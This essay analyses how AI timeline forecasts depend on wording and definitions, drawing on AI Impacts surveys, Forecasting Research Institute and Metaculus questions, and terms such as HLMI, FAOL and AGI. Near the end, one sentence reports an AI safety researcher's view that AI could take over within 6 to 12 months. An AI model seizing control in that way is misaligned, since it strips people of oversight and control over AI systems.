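AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The survey asked when machines would outperform people at everything, and it worded the question in two ways.

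One group of 1,714 people answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...".

Another 774 people answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for each one "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

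Both questions excluded anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so an AI that could do every job would count even if no employer used it.

The forecast for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore moved the 50% date 69 years later.

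The other surveys found similar gaps. AI Impacts ran the latest one in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the survey's median forecasts as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

| Survey | Median year for HLMI | Median year for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
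| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 answers are now almost two years old. According to Portfolio, the survey probably also included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and averaged the curves. Each median year above is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, not the middle of the individual answers.

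### Why FAOL should not come later

If event A implies event B, B cannot come later than A. For example, anyone who has finished a marathon has already run ten kilometers. Forecasts must therefore give B at least as high a probability as A of happening by any given year, and a median year no later than A's.

If every person's forecast in a survey follows the rule, the survey's average probability of B is also at least as high as its average probability of A in every year.

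HLMI seems to imply FAOL, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do everything a bookkeeper does, better and for less money, they can presumably replace the bookkeeper. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and might arrive earlier, since "every task" could include things that nobody does for a living.

Machines could be cheaper than a person at every task in a job but not at the job as a whole. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, for which a person charges $10 each and machines cost $9 each. If a different machine does each task and each of the nine handovers costs $2, the machines cost $108 in total, while the person costs $100. However, handing over work is arguably a task too, and HLMI requires machines to do it more cheaply than people. Even if it isn't a task, falling costs would probably close a gap this small within a few years rather than 69.

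Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey assigned people to questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and write that they do not know what causes it.

### What could explain the gap

Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The other respondents may have allowed for wars, pandemics or other disasters that would stop AI research, which would make their forecast dates later.

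The answers suggest that this instruction explains only a small part of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists what people answered before anyone fitted curves. Half of the respondents gave the probability that each target would be reached within a certain number of years. These were the average answers in 2023:

| Years after the survey | HLMI | FAOL |
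|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 6% |
| 20 | 35% | 12% |
| 40 | 55% | Not asked |
| 50 | Not asked | 25% |

The forecast probability of FAOL within ten years was only a third of that of HLMI. If the two are the same event and the instruction is the only reason for the difference, the people who answered about FAOL must have seen at least a two-thirds chance of a disaster stopping AI research within ten years. It is hard to believe that AI researchers were so pessimistic in 2023. The risk of a disaster also adds up over time, so it should have made little difference after ten years and much more after 20, but FAOL was about a third as likely as HLMI over both periods.

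The order of the questions could matter more. Before asking for a date for FAOL, the survey asked when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. It then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and to give a date for it. Someone who has just decided that nursery teaching won't be fully automatable for 80 years can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations.

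The people who answered about HLMI had no such reminder. They were asked about "every task", which includes everything a nursery teacher does, but they may have thought of tasks such as translating a text or writing a program. If so, the later FAOL date was more carefully considered. But the reminder could also have made the FAOL dates too late. Someone who has already given dates for five occupations, spread over several decades, may add a few more decades for all the others to be safe.

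People may also understand a job as more than its tasks. A task usually has a clear beginning and end, such as folding a basket of laundry. Running a school also involves noticing unreported problems, knowing the families and taking the blame when something goes wrong. Strictly speaking, these are tasks, but someone reading "every task" may not think of them.

The word "occupation" may also make people think of layoffs, unions and laws, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their review for RAND, which describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Since researchers misread the definition while writing a report about forecasts, some people filling in a 15-minute survey probably did too.

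Adamczewski found a split in the FAOL forecasts that fits this explanation. When he looked at the probability each person's curve gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, one large group was near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI forecasts never split this way. Some people may have understood FAOL as another name for HLMI, and others as a change in society that could take centuries. But the same split could appear if everyone understood the question the same way and disagreed about whether machines can ever replace certain workers, such as priests.

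AI Impacts could test these explanations fairly easily. It could give the no-disruption instruction to half of the people asked about FAOL, or ask half of them about FAOL before the separate occupations. It could also ask some people both questions and have them explain any difference between their answers. It already tests new questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and could do the same here.

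### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecast dates for the same target can also differ depending on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. AI Impacts gave all its respondents the same definition of HLMI, but asked half of them questions such as how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, and the other half questions such as how likely HLMI was within 20 years.

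Respondents who were asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI in about 2040, 17 years after the survey, while the answers of those who were asked for probabilities put it in about 2057, 34 years after the survey. The published median of 2047 combines the two halves. It would have been about seven years earlier if AI Impacts had asked everyone for years, and about ten years later if it had asked everyone for probabilities.

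The effect also appears for targets other than HLMI. When asked for the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, respondents gave a median answer of 50%. When asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. Retail sales is a familiar job, so confusion about what the target means probably doesn't explain the difference.

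One possible reason is that asking for a year assumes the event will happen. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive can't name a year by which it is 90% likely. She has to leave the question blank, write down a very large number or pretend to be more confident than she is. A few people apparently chose large numbers, because the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Someone asked instead for the probability that HLMI will arrive by a fixed year can give a low one.

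The years in a question may also suggest an answer. People asked for probabilities 10, 20 and 40 years from now may assume that those are the interesting years and spread their answers across them. Grace and colleagues don't settle which way of asking gives better forecasts, but they treat the size of such effects as evidence that the survey's forecast dates are not an accurate guide to the future.

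This effect doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the gap appears whichever way AI Impacts asks the question. Among respondents who gave years, the median answer was 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for FAOL in the 2016 survey. These are medians of the answers themselves, so the late dates for FAOL don't come from the curves that AI Impacts fits to the answers, either.

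### Which date people quote

Articles that report the survey's forecasts tend to give only one of its two dates. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Those six reported that AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2047, but left out the 2116 date that a second group of the same researchers gave for FAOL.

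AI Impacts has sometimes done the same. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave only an HLMI date, then 2059, though it acknowledged that leaving out the answers about FAOL biased the result. (Grace and colleagues later put the 2022 date at 2060.)

Adamczewski would combine the answers to both questions, since he considers them two ways of asking about the same event. Weighting them equally gives a median year of 2073. He prefers a range to a single year, and suggests reporting that the experts consider full automation 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

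Combining the answers makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, because the difference between them is then a kind of measurement error that averaging may reduce. But if many respondents took FAOL to mean something harder, such as machines actually replacing every worker, 2073 is not a forecast of either target. Adamczewski replies that if AI Impacts publishes two dates, people will choose the one they like. He also points out that AI Impacts already combines the people who gave years with those who gave probabilities. That is easier to defend, because those two groups had the same target. Until someone explains the gap, it is safer to quote both dates with the definitions of their targets.

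Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. A field that had covered half the distance in ten years, for example, would need another ten at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Its closeness to the HLMI figure doesn't show that the HLMI date is right, because each person estimated only one field, such as computer vision, and HLMI requires even the slowest field to reach human level. The method also assumes that the last part of the distance is no harder than the rest.

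### An easier target with the same name

Two surveys can also use the same name for different targets. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom also surveyed experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016).

Müller and Bostrom's definition sets a much lower bar than HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys. It covers most professions instead of every task, requires the machine only to equal a typical human, and has no cost limit. An AI that could do 60% of professions as well as an ordinary worker, at twice the price, would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not the AI Impacts one. Any AI that met the AI Impacts definition would almost certainly meet Müller and Bostrom's too, so by the implication rule, Müller and Bostrom's target should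 be reached no later.

Mixing up the two definitions could make a forecast look much worse than it was. If AI can do 60% of professions by 2035, a reader who applies Müller and Bostrom's definition to the 2047 date will think the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a date 12 years too late. But those researchers were forecasting when machines would do everything, which might still be decades away in 2035.

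### The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also asked its panel about AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale, put a question about AGI to the same panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how people performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
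- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The definition specifies most of what a forecast target needs, including the tasks, the humans to compare against, the cost and the exclusion of physical work. It also fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as people start to use better tools. The definition is demanding because falling short in one occupation is enough to delay AGI. An AI that could do the work of every lawyer, accountant and programmer would not qualify if it could do only 85% of a film editor's tasks.

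The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, meaning that most panelists would agree it existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel's superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. To include it, we can multiply each probability by 80%:

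| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance by then overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%, not 50%. If it rises steadily to 60% by 2065, it reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

This calculation is only approximate, because the 80% and the years are both medians across many people. The person with the middle probability may not be the person with the middle date. Imagine a panel of three:

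| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives by then | Overall median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 2070 | 2070 |
| Ben | 80% | 2035 | About 2040 |
| Carla | 45% | 2050 | None before 2100 |

This panel has the same published results as the real one, a median chance of 80% and a median year of 2050. But the median of the three overall dates is 2070, not 2057. To find the real figure, the institute would have to calculate each expert's overall date and then take the median.

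Even so, 2057 is surprisingly late, since the 2024 survey put HLMI in 2042, about 15 years earlier. HLMI, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would meet nearly all of the institute's criteria, which leave out physical work and allow a much higher cost. By the implication rule, the institute's AGI should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

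This comparison is weaker than the one between HLMI and FAOL because the two surveys had different respondents and took place at different times. The institute's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. Differences between the questions could also make the institute's date later. The institute's AGI must be on sale, while HLMI only has to be feasible, and HLMI respondents had to assume that no disaster would interrupt science. The institute's question was about occupations, like the FAOL question, but its date is still about 40 years earlier than the 2024 forecast for FAOL.

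### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

The institute asked the panelists when more than half of them would agree that AI had met the two criteria, not when AI would meet them. One reason to ask this way is that nobody could realistically test an AI on 90% of the tasks in every office job. A vote is much easier to organize, and a majority of well-informed people would probably recognize a system that clearly met the criteria.

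But, as with the panel's forecasts on the Technological Richter Scale, the answer then depends on the voters as well as on AI. Suppose two panelists both believe that AI will meet the criteria in 2045. One expects the other panelists to agree immediately and answers 2045. The other remembers how people argued about whether OpenAI's Astra was AGI, expects ten years of similar arguments, and answers 2055. The panel's membership will also change, so someone forecasting a vote in 2060 has to guess who will be voting.

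The institute had asked a similar question in an earlier survey, which described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. After commenters objected on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the panel, the institute changed the text to match the question.

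The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. If everyone on a panel of 100 is sure that exactly 23 members will choose the rapid scenario, the average answer is 23%, but the chance that most will choose it is zero. The 23% also isn't the probability that progress will be rapid, because the 77 members who choose other scenarios might be wrong.

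The AGI question avoids part of this problem because it asks for a probability, though it is the probability of a vote. The heading of the institute's summary gives 2050 as the median date for AGI, but leaves out that the experts were forecasting a vote and that the date assumes AGI arrives this century.

A footnote to the same post adds a different definition, under which AGI arrives when an AI product does better than the best humans at nearly all non-physical work tasks. An AI could meet either definition without meeting the other:

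| Imaginary AI system | Two criteria | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Beats 95% of professionals at every office task, but never the best one | Yes | No |
| Beats the best person at 97% of all office tasks, but can do only half of a judge's work | No | Yes |
| Beats the best person at everything, at eight times the cost of human labor | No | Yes |

The institute presents the two criteria as its definition when it reports the forecasts, so they are the ones to quote with the 2050 date. Someone who read only the footnote would think the experts had forecast when AI would overtake the best people in the world, not just nine out of ten professionals.

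A poll with an easier definition got much earlier dates. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. In total, about two thirds expected AGI to exist by 2031, while the institute's experts put the chance of that below 20%.

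Some of this difference must come from the definitions, since "a wide range" of tasks is much less than 90% of the tasks in every office job. But the poll was also small, asked different people, and took place a month after OpenAI released Astra, while the institute's survey took place four months before the release. To find out how much the wording matters, someone would have to give the two definitions to random halves of the same group, as AI Impacts did with tasks and occupations.

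## Separating a change of target from a change of belief

The Cybernews poll and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave very different dates for AGI. Forecasts can differ like this because they may be about different events, the organizers may have asked for them in different ways, or the forecasters may have different beliefs about AI. Only the beliefs are evidence about how fast AI will improve.

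Müller and Bostrom's HLMI and the AI Impacts version are different events with the same name. The gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts seems to come mostly from the wording, because the two targets are nearly the same event. When Kokotajlo decided that an automated coder would need a shorter time horizon than he had thought, he changed a belief, because the milestone stayed the same.

### One forecaster and four targets

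A survey organizer can tell a change of target from a change of belief by keeping the written criteria fixed, asking the same people about both targets in the same format, and checking that their answers are consistent. The criteria have to include the test conditions, since Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness.

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster, Priya, gives median arrival years for four targets: 2031 for the automated coder, 2045 for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, 2041 for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, and 2060 for transformative AI under Karnofsky's short definition.

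Priya's dates for HLMI and AGI can't both be right. HLMI would meet nearly all of the institute's criteria for AGI, so AGI should come no more than a year or two later, which allows time for a company to put the system on sale. When the interviewer points this out, Priya explains that she had been thinking of tasks people do at a computer and had forgotten about plumbing. She changes her date for HLMI to 2050. Her view of AI hasn't changed, but she now understands the question. Her date for transformative AI can't be checked this way, because transformative AI could come before or after the others.

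Two years later she answers the same questions again:

| Target | Median year given in 2026 | Median year given in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2031 | 2029 |
| AGI (the institute's definition) | 2045 | 2040 |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | 2050 | 2046 |
| Transformative AI (short definition) | 2060 | 2057 |

Suppose a newspaper reported her AGI date in 2026 and her automated coder date in 2028, both times under the headline "When will AI match us?" Its readers would think she had moved her forecast 16 years earlier. Her two sets of answers let us divide up the 16 years:

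2045 − 2029 = (2045 − 2040) + (2040 − 2029) = 5 + 11

Of the 16 years, five come from a change of belief about AGI and 11 from switching to an easier target. We could also start with the automated coder. Her date for that moved by only two years, and in 2026 it was 14 years earlier than her date for AGI. This way, two years come from a change of belief and 14 from the change of target. Both splits are correct, and they differ because what she learned between 2026 and 2028 affected her view of office work in general more than her view of coding. The new target therefore explains 11 to 14 of the 16 years. We could not have calculated this range if she had answered only about the automated coder in 2028.

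A person asked about several targets may space out her dates to look consistent. An organizer can reduce this by varying the order of the questions, or by giving some people only one of them. An organizer could also ask AI forecasting systems about dozens of slightly different targets for very little money. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), these systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. That record doesn't show that they can forecast AGI, but their answers could still show how much a change of wording affects a forecast.

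### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has for years asked about two targets, the first "weakly general AI" and the first "general AI". To qualify as either, a system must meet all the criteria on a list.

| Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
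| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

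In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes some common sense to understand. In "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", for example, the system has to identify "it" as the ladder.

Both questions require a single "unified" system, so a developer can't join four specialized programs together. For weakly general AI, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in the game. The developer can demonstrate the system or credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. A typical college graduate should easily manage everything on the weaker list, but Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stronger question on another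 forecasting site, requires only that some humans can do each task.

An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the same four tests but calls a system that passes them "an artificial general intelligence". An old Metaculus forecast for "AGI" is therefore about the same event as a new forecast for "weakly general AI", but a different event from a new forecast for "general AI".

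### Why did the date for weakly general AI get later?

The forecasts have moved in a surprising way:

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although AI models improved a great deal. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including himself, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. It would be odd if people became more pessimistic about AI progress because it was faster than they expected.

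A simpler explanation for much of the delay is that time passed and nobody announced a qualifying system. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between these dates, the forecast gave about a 36% chance by late July 2026. Someone who learned only that no system had qualified by then would spread the remaining 64% over later dates, in proportion to the old forecast. Her new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 68% chance (36% plus half of 64%), around the middle of 2029.

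The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier than that. This rough calculation suggests that forecasters had become more optimistic about the time remaining even as their date moved later. The date for the first general AI moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026, which supports this.

The Metaculus figures, however, don't track the same people over time. The weaker question had 1,523 forecasters in February 2025, according to Metaculus, and about 1,800 in July 2026. Some of the change in the forecast could come from new forecasters or from old forecasts that nobody updated.

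### Does one criterion decide the date?

A list of criteria can produce a late date even when none of them is especially hard. Suppose that for each of four tests there is an 84% chance that some system can pass it by 2028, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all four can be passed by then is 0.84⁴, or about 50%, so the median date for the whole list is 2028, even though each test alone is very likely to be passable by that year. In reality the chances are correlated, because a better model does better at most things, so the effect is smaller.

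Some criteria are hard to meet for reasons unrelated to how capable AI is. The annual Loebner Prize contest no longer exists. The criterion requires only a test of the same kind, but somebody has to organize it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the machine fail. A judge could quickly expose most chatbots by asking for something their developers have trained them to refuse. A company could remove those refusals, but it would gain little from selling a chatbot that pretends to be human.

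The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is even less a test of ability. A system could get every problem right and still not qualify, because a model that learned from much of the public internet has probably seen more than ten. Outsiders can't check how many it has seen.

The video game looks like less of an obstacle. In May 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected that by January 2026 AI would be able to learn the game in under 30 minutes, well before the median date for the whole list. But a trader in Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. Companies may have no reason to test their best model on a game from 1984.

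The date for weakly general AI may therefore depend partly on when someone runs the tests. The discussion on Metaculus doesn't settle this. On the question that Anthony (2020) opened, users can vote on "key factors" that might change the date. In October 2025, the two most popular were a war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, which is presumably a joke. None of the top five factors mentioned the Loebner Prize, the SAT or the game.

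The robot requirement is the most likely reason for the late date for the first general AI. In October 2025, the median forecast for an AI passing a long, adversarial Turing test was May 2029, according to a separate question listed on the page for Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). The median for the first general AI was about four years later. The exam questions probably don't explain this gap, because Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 already scored 86.4% on a standard set of them in 2023. Assembling a model car requires a robot with good hands, and language models controlling robots still fail at laundry. But different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the robot requirement. Metaculus could measure it by asking the same forecasters for a date with the requirement and a date without it.

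The names are also misleading about the order, because a robot-controlling system that had studied 200 SAT exams could meet every criterion for the first general AI and still fail those for weakly general AI. Meeting the stronger criteria would not persuade everyone that AGI had arrived, either. Traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that met them AGI.

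### What a new term can do to a forecast

A replacement for "AGI" can do four things to a forecast. It can require AI to do more or less of the same kind of thing. It can change the kind of event being forecast, for example from an ability to an effect on the economy. It can give a new name to an event that already had one. Or it can leave no date to forecast, because no observation would show that the target had been reached or because it was reached long ago.

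The table compares each term with AGI in the sense of AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks:

| Term | What it does | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | Raises the bar to top experts | Same or later |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Raises the bar to every task, at lower cost | Same or later |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Moves the bar to most professions, some of them physical | Probably later |
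| FAOL | Relabels HLMI, if occupations are only sets of tasks | Should match HLMI, but is decades later in surveys |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Raises the bar far above humans | Later |
| Powerful AI | Raises the bar and adds a requirement for computing capacity | Later |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Set several bars | Earlier or later, depending on the level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' 100% | Sets a precise bar and keeps the name | Either way |
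| Automated coder | Limits the bar to one kind of work | Probably earlier |
| PASTA | Limits the bar to science and technology, including experiments | Either way |
| SAI | Changes the event from doing tasks to learning them, and raises the bar | Either way |
| Transformative AI | Changes the event to an effect on the world | Either way |
| Artificial capable intelligence | Changes the event to making a profit | Either way |
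| Weakly general AI | Relabels what Metaculus used to call AGI | None |
| Personal superintelligence, useful general intelligence | Leave nothing to date | No date possible |
| "Super intelligence" in Trump's order | Relabels AI in general | Already reached |

If a new term only raises or lowers the threshold, readers can often predict whether the forecast date should become earlier or later, and a forecast that moves the other way needs an explanation. They can't predict the direction if the term changes the kind of event, such as from what an AI can do to the effect it has, because an AI may have the ability without the effect, or the reverse. Forecasts of both events can be useful, but the number of years between them doesn't measure a difference in optimism.

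If a target's name changes but its criteria don't, its forecast date should stay the same. Metaculus could test how much forecasters respond to a name by showing half of them the criteria for weakly general AI under the old title and the other half the same criteria under a new one. Any large difference between the two groups' forecasts would come from the title.

Keeping the word "AGI" can also leave a forecast with no defined event to date. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year, made nine predictions in October 2026, and the last is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it is the only one that needs a definition and lacks one. The report usually grades its predictions strictly, and one with several conditions must meet all of them. It judged two of the previous year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three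 wrong. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consulting firm Forrester, uses a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier, under which AGI arrived with Astra in September 2026. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the median expert thinks AGI in 2027 is very unlikely. A grader could therefore justify marking the prediction right or wrong by choosing between these definitions.

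### Disagreement under the same definition

Better definitions can't remove the disagreements about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people still disagree a good deal when they share the same definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

This judgment comes from reading other people's work, not from an experiment. The review also makes the kind of mistake it warns about. It attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to the AI Impacts dates, which makes the gap between HLMI and FAOL look like the effect of a much harder target.

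But one survey result in the review supports its conclusion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous mathematics problems) by 2040. A quarter of them gave a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. This target is much harder to misunderstand than AGI, so most of the disagreement is probably about AI.

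Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026 after a report by METR, and the AI Futures Project published another timelines update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the changes but not with the project's date. He thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is somewhat less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, while the project considers it more likely. Both are forecasting the project's own milestone, so replacing the term "AGI" cannot reduce their disagreement any further.

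Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement to three questions: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough, how quickly the economy will adopt AI, and how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. The choice of target determines which of these questions matter. Suppose two forecasters both expect an automated coder in 2032, but one thinks companies will take five years to reorganize around advanced AI and the other thinks they will take 30. They will disagree if the target is changed to transformative AI. A new target can therefore create a disagreement between people who had none, or hide one that still exists.

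### Definitions and policy advice

The choice of definition can also affect what people do. In 2024 RAND ran exercises in which participants advised a fictional US president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first learned that China had started a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said its system had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

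The advice depended on how much time participants thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the lead over China in exchange for an understanding with it.

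Sarma and colleagues later wrote that the recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the time available. Predd and colleagues' own summary is milder and doesn't give the size of the effect. The participants also chose their own definitions, so someone who already favored a tough policy toward China may have chosen one that made AGI sound decisive. In that case, changing the definition wouldn't have changed the advice. RAND could test this by randomly assigning each participant one of two written definitions.

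### Can a target change what it predicts?

A forecast target can also influence the research it is supposed to predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was growing at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry later used the trend to plan its research, and companies expected to lose business if they fell behind it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

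The same could happen with AI. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the accepted definition of AGI can change public research priorities and the value of companies, because the definition determines when someone can announce success. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so it has a reason to assign people and computing power to that rather than to robots that do laundry. If the whole industry did this, the automated researcher might arrive earlier and the first AI to meet Metaculus' criteria for general AI might arrive later, unless the automated researcher then solved robotics.

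If companies train their models specifically to pass a test of coding ability, a forecast for that test may come true on time but be much less useful for predicting how well the models do other work.

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until their safety and security are much better. If they took his advice, his prediction might help prevent a takeover.

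Forecasters could try to separate this effect by giving two dates, one assuming that companies adopt the target as a goal and one assuming that they don't. These conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one of the two situations will occur. AI forecasters may not help much yet. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.
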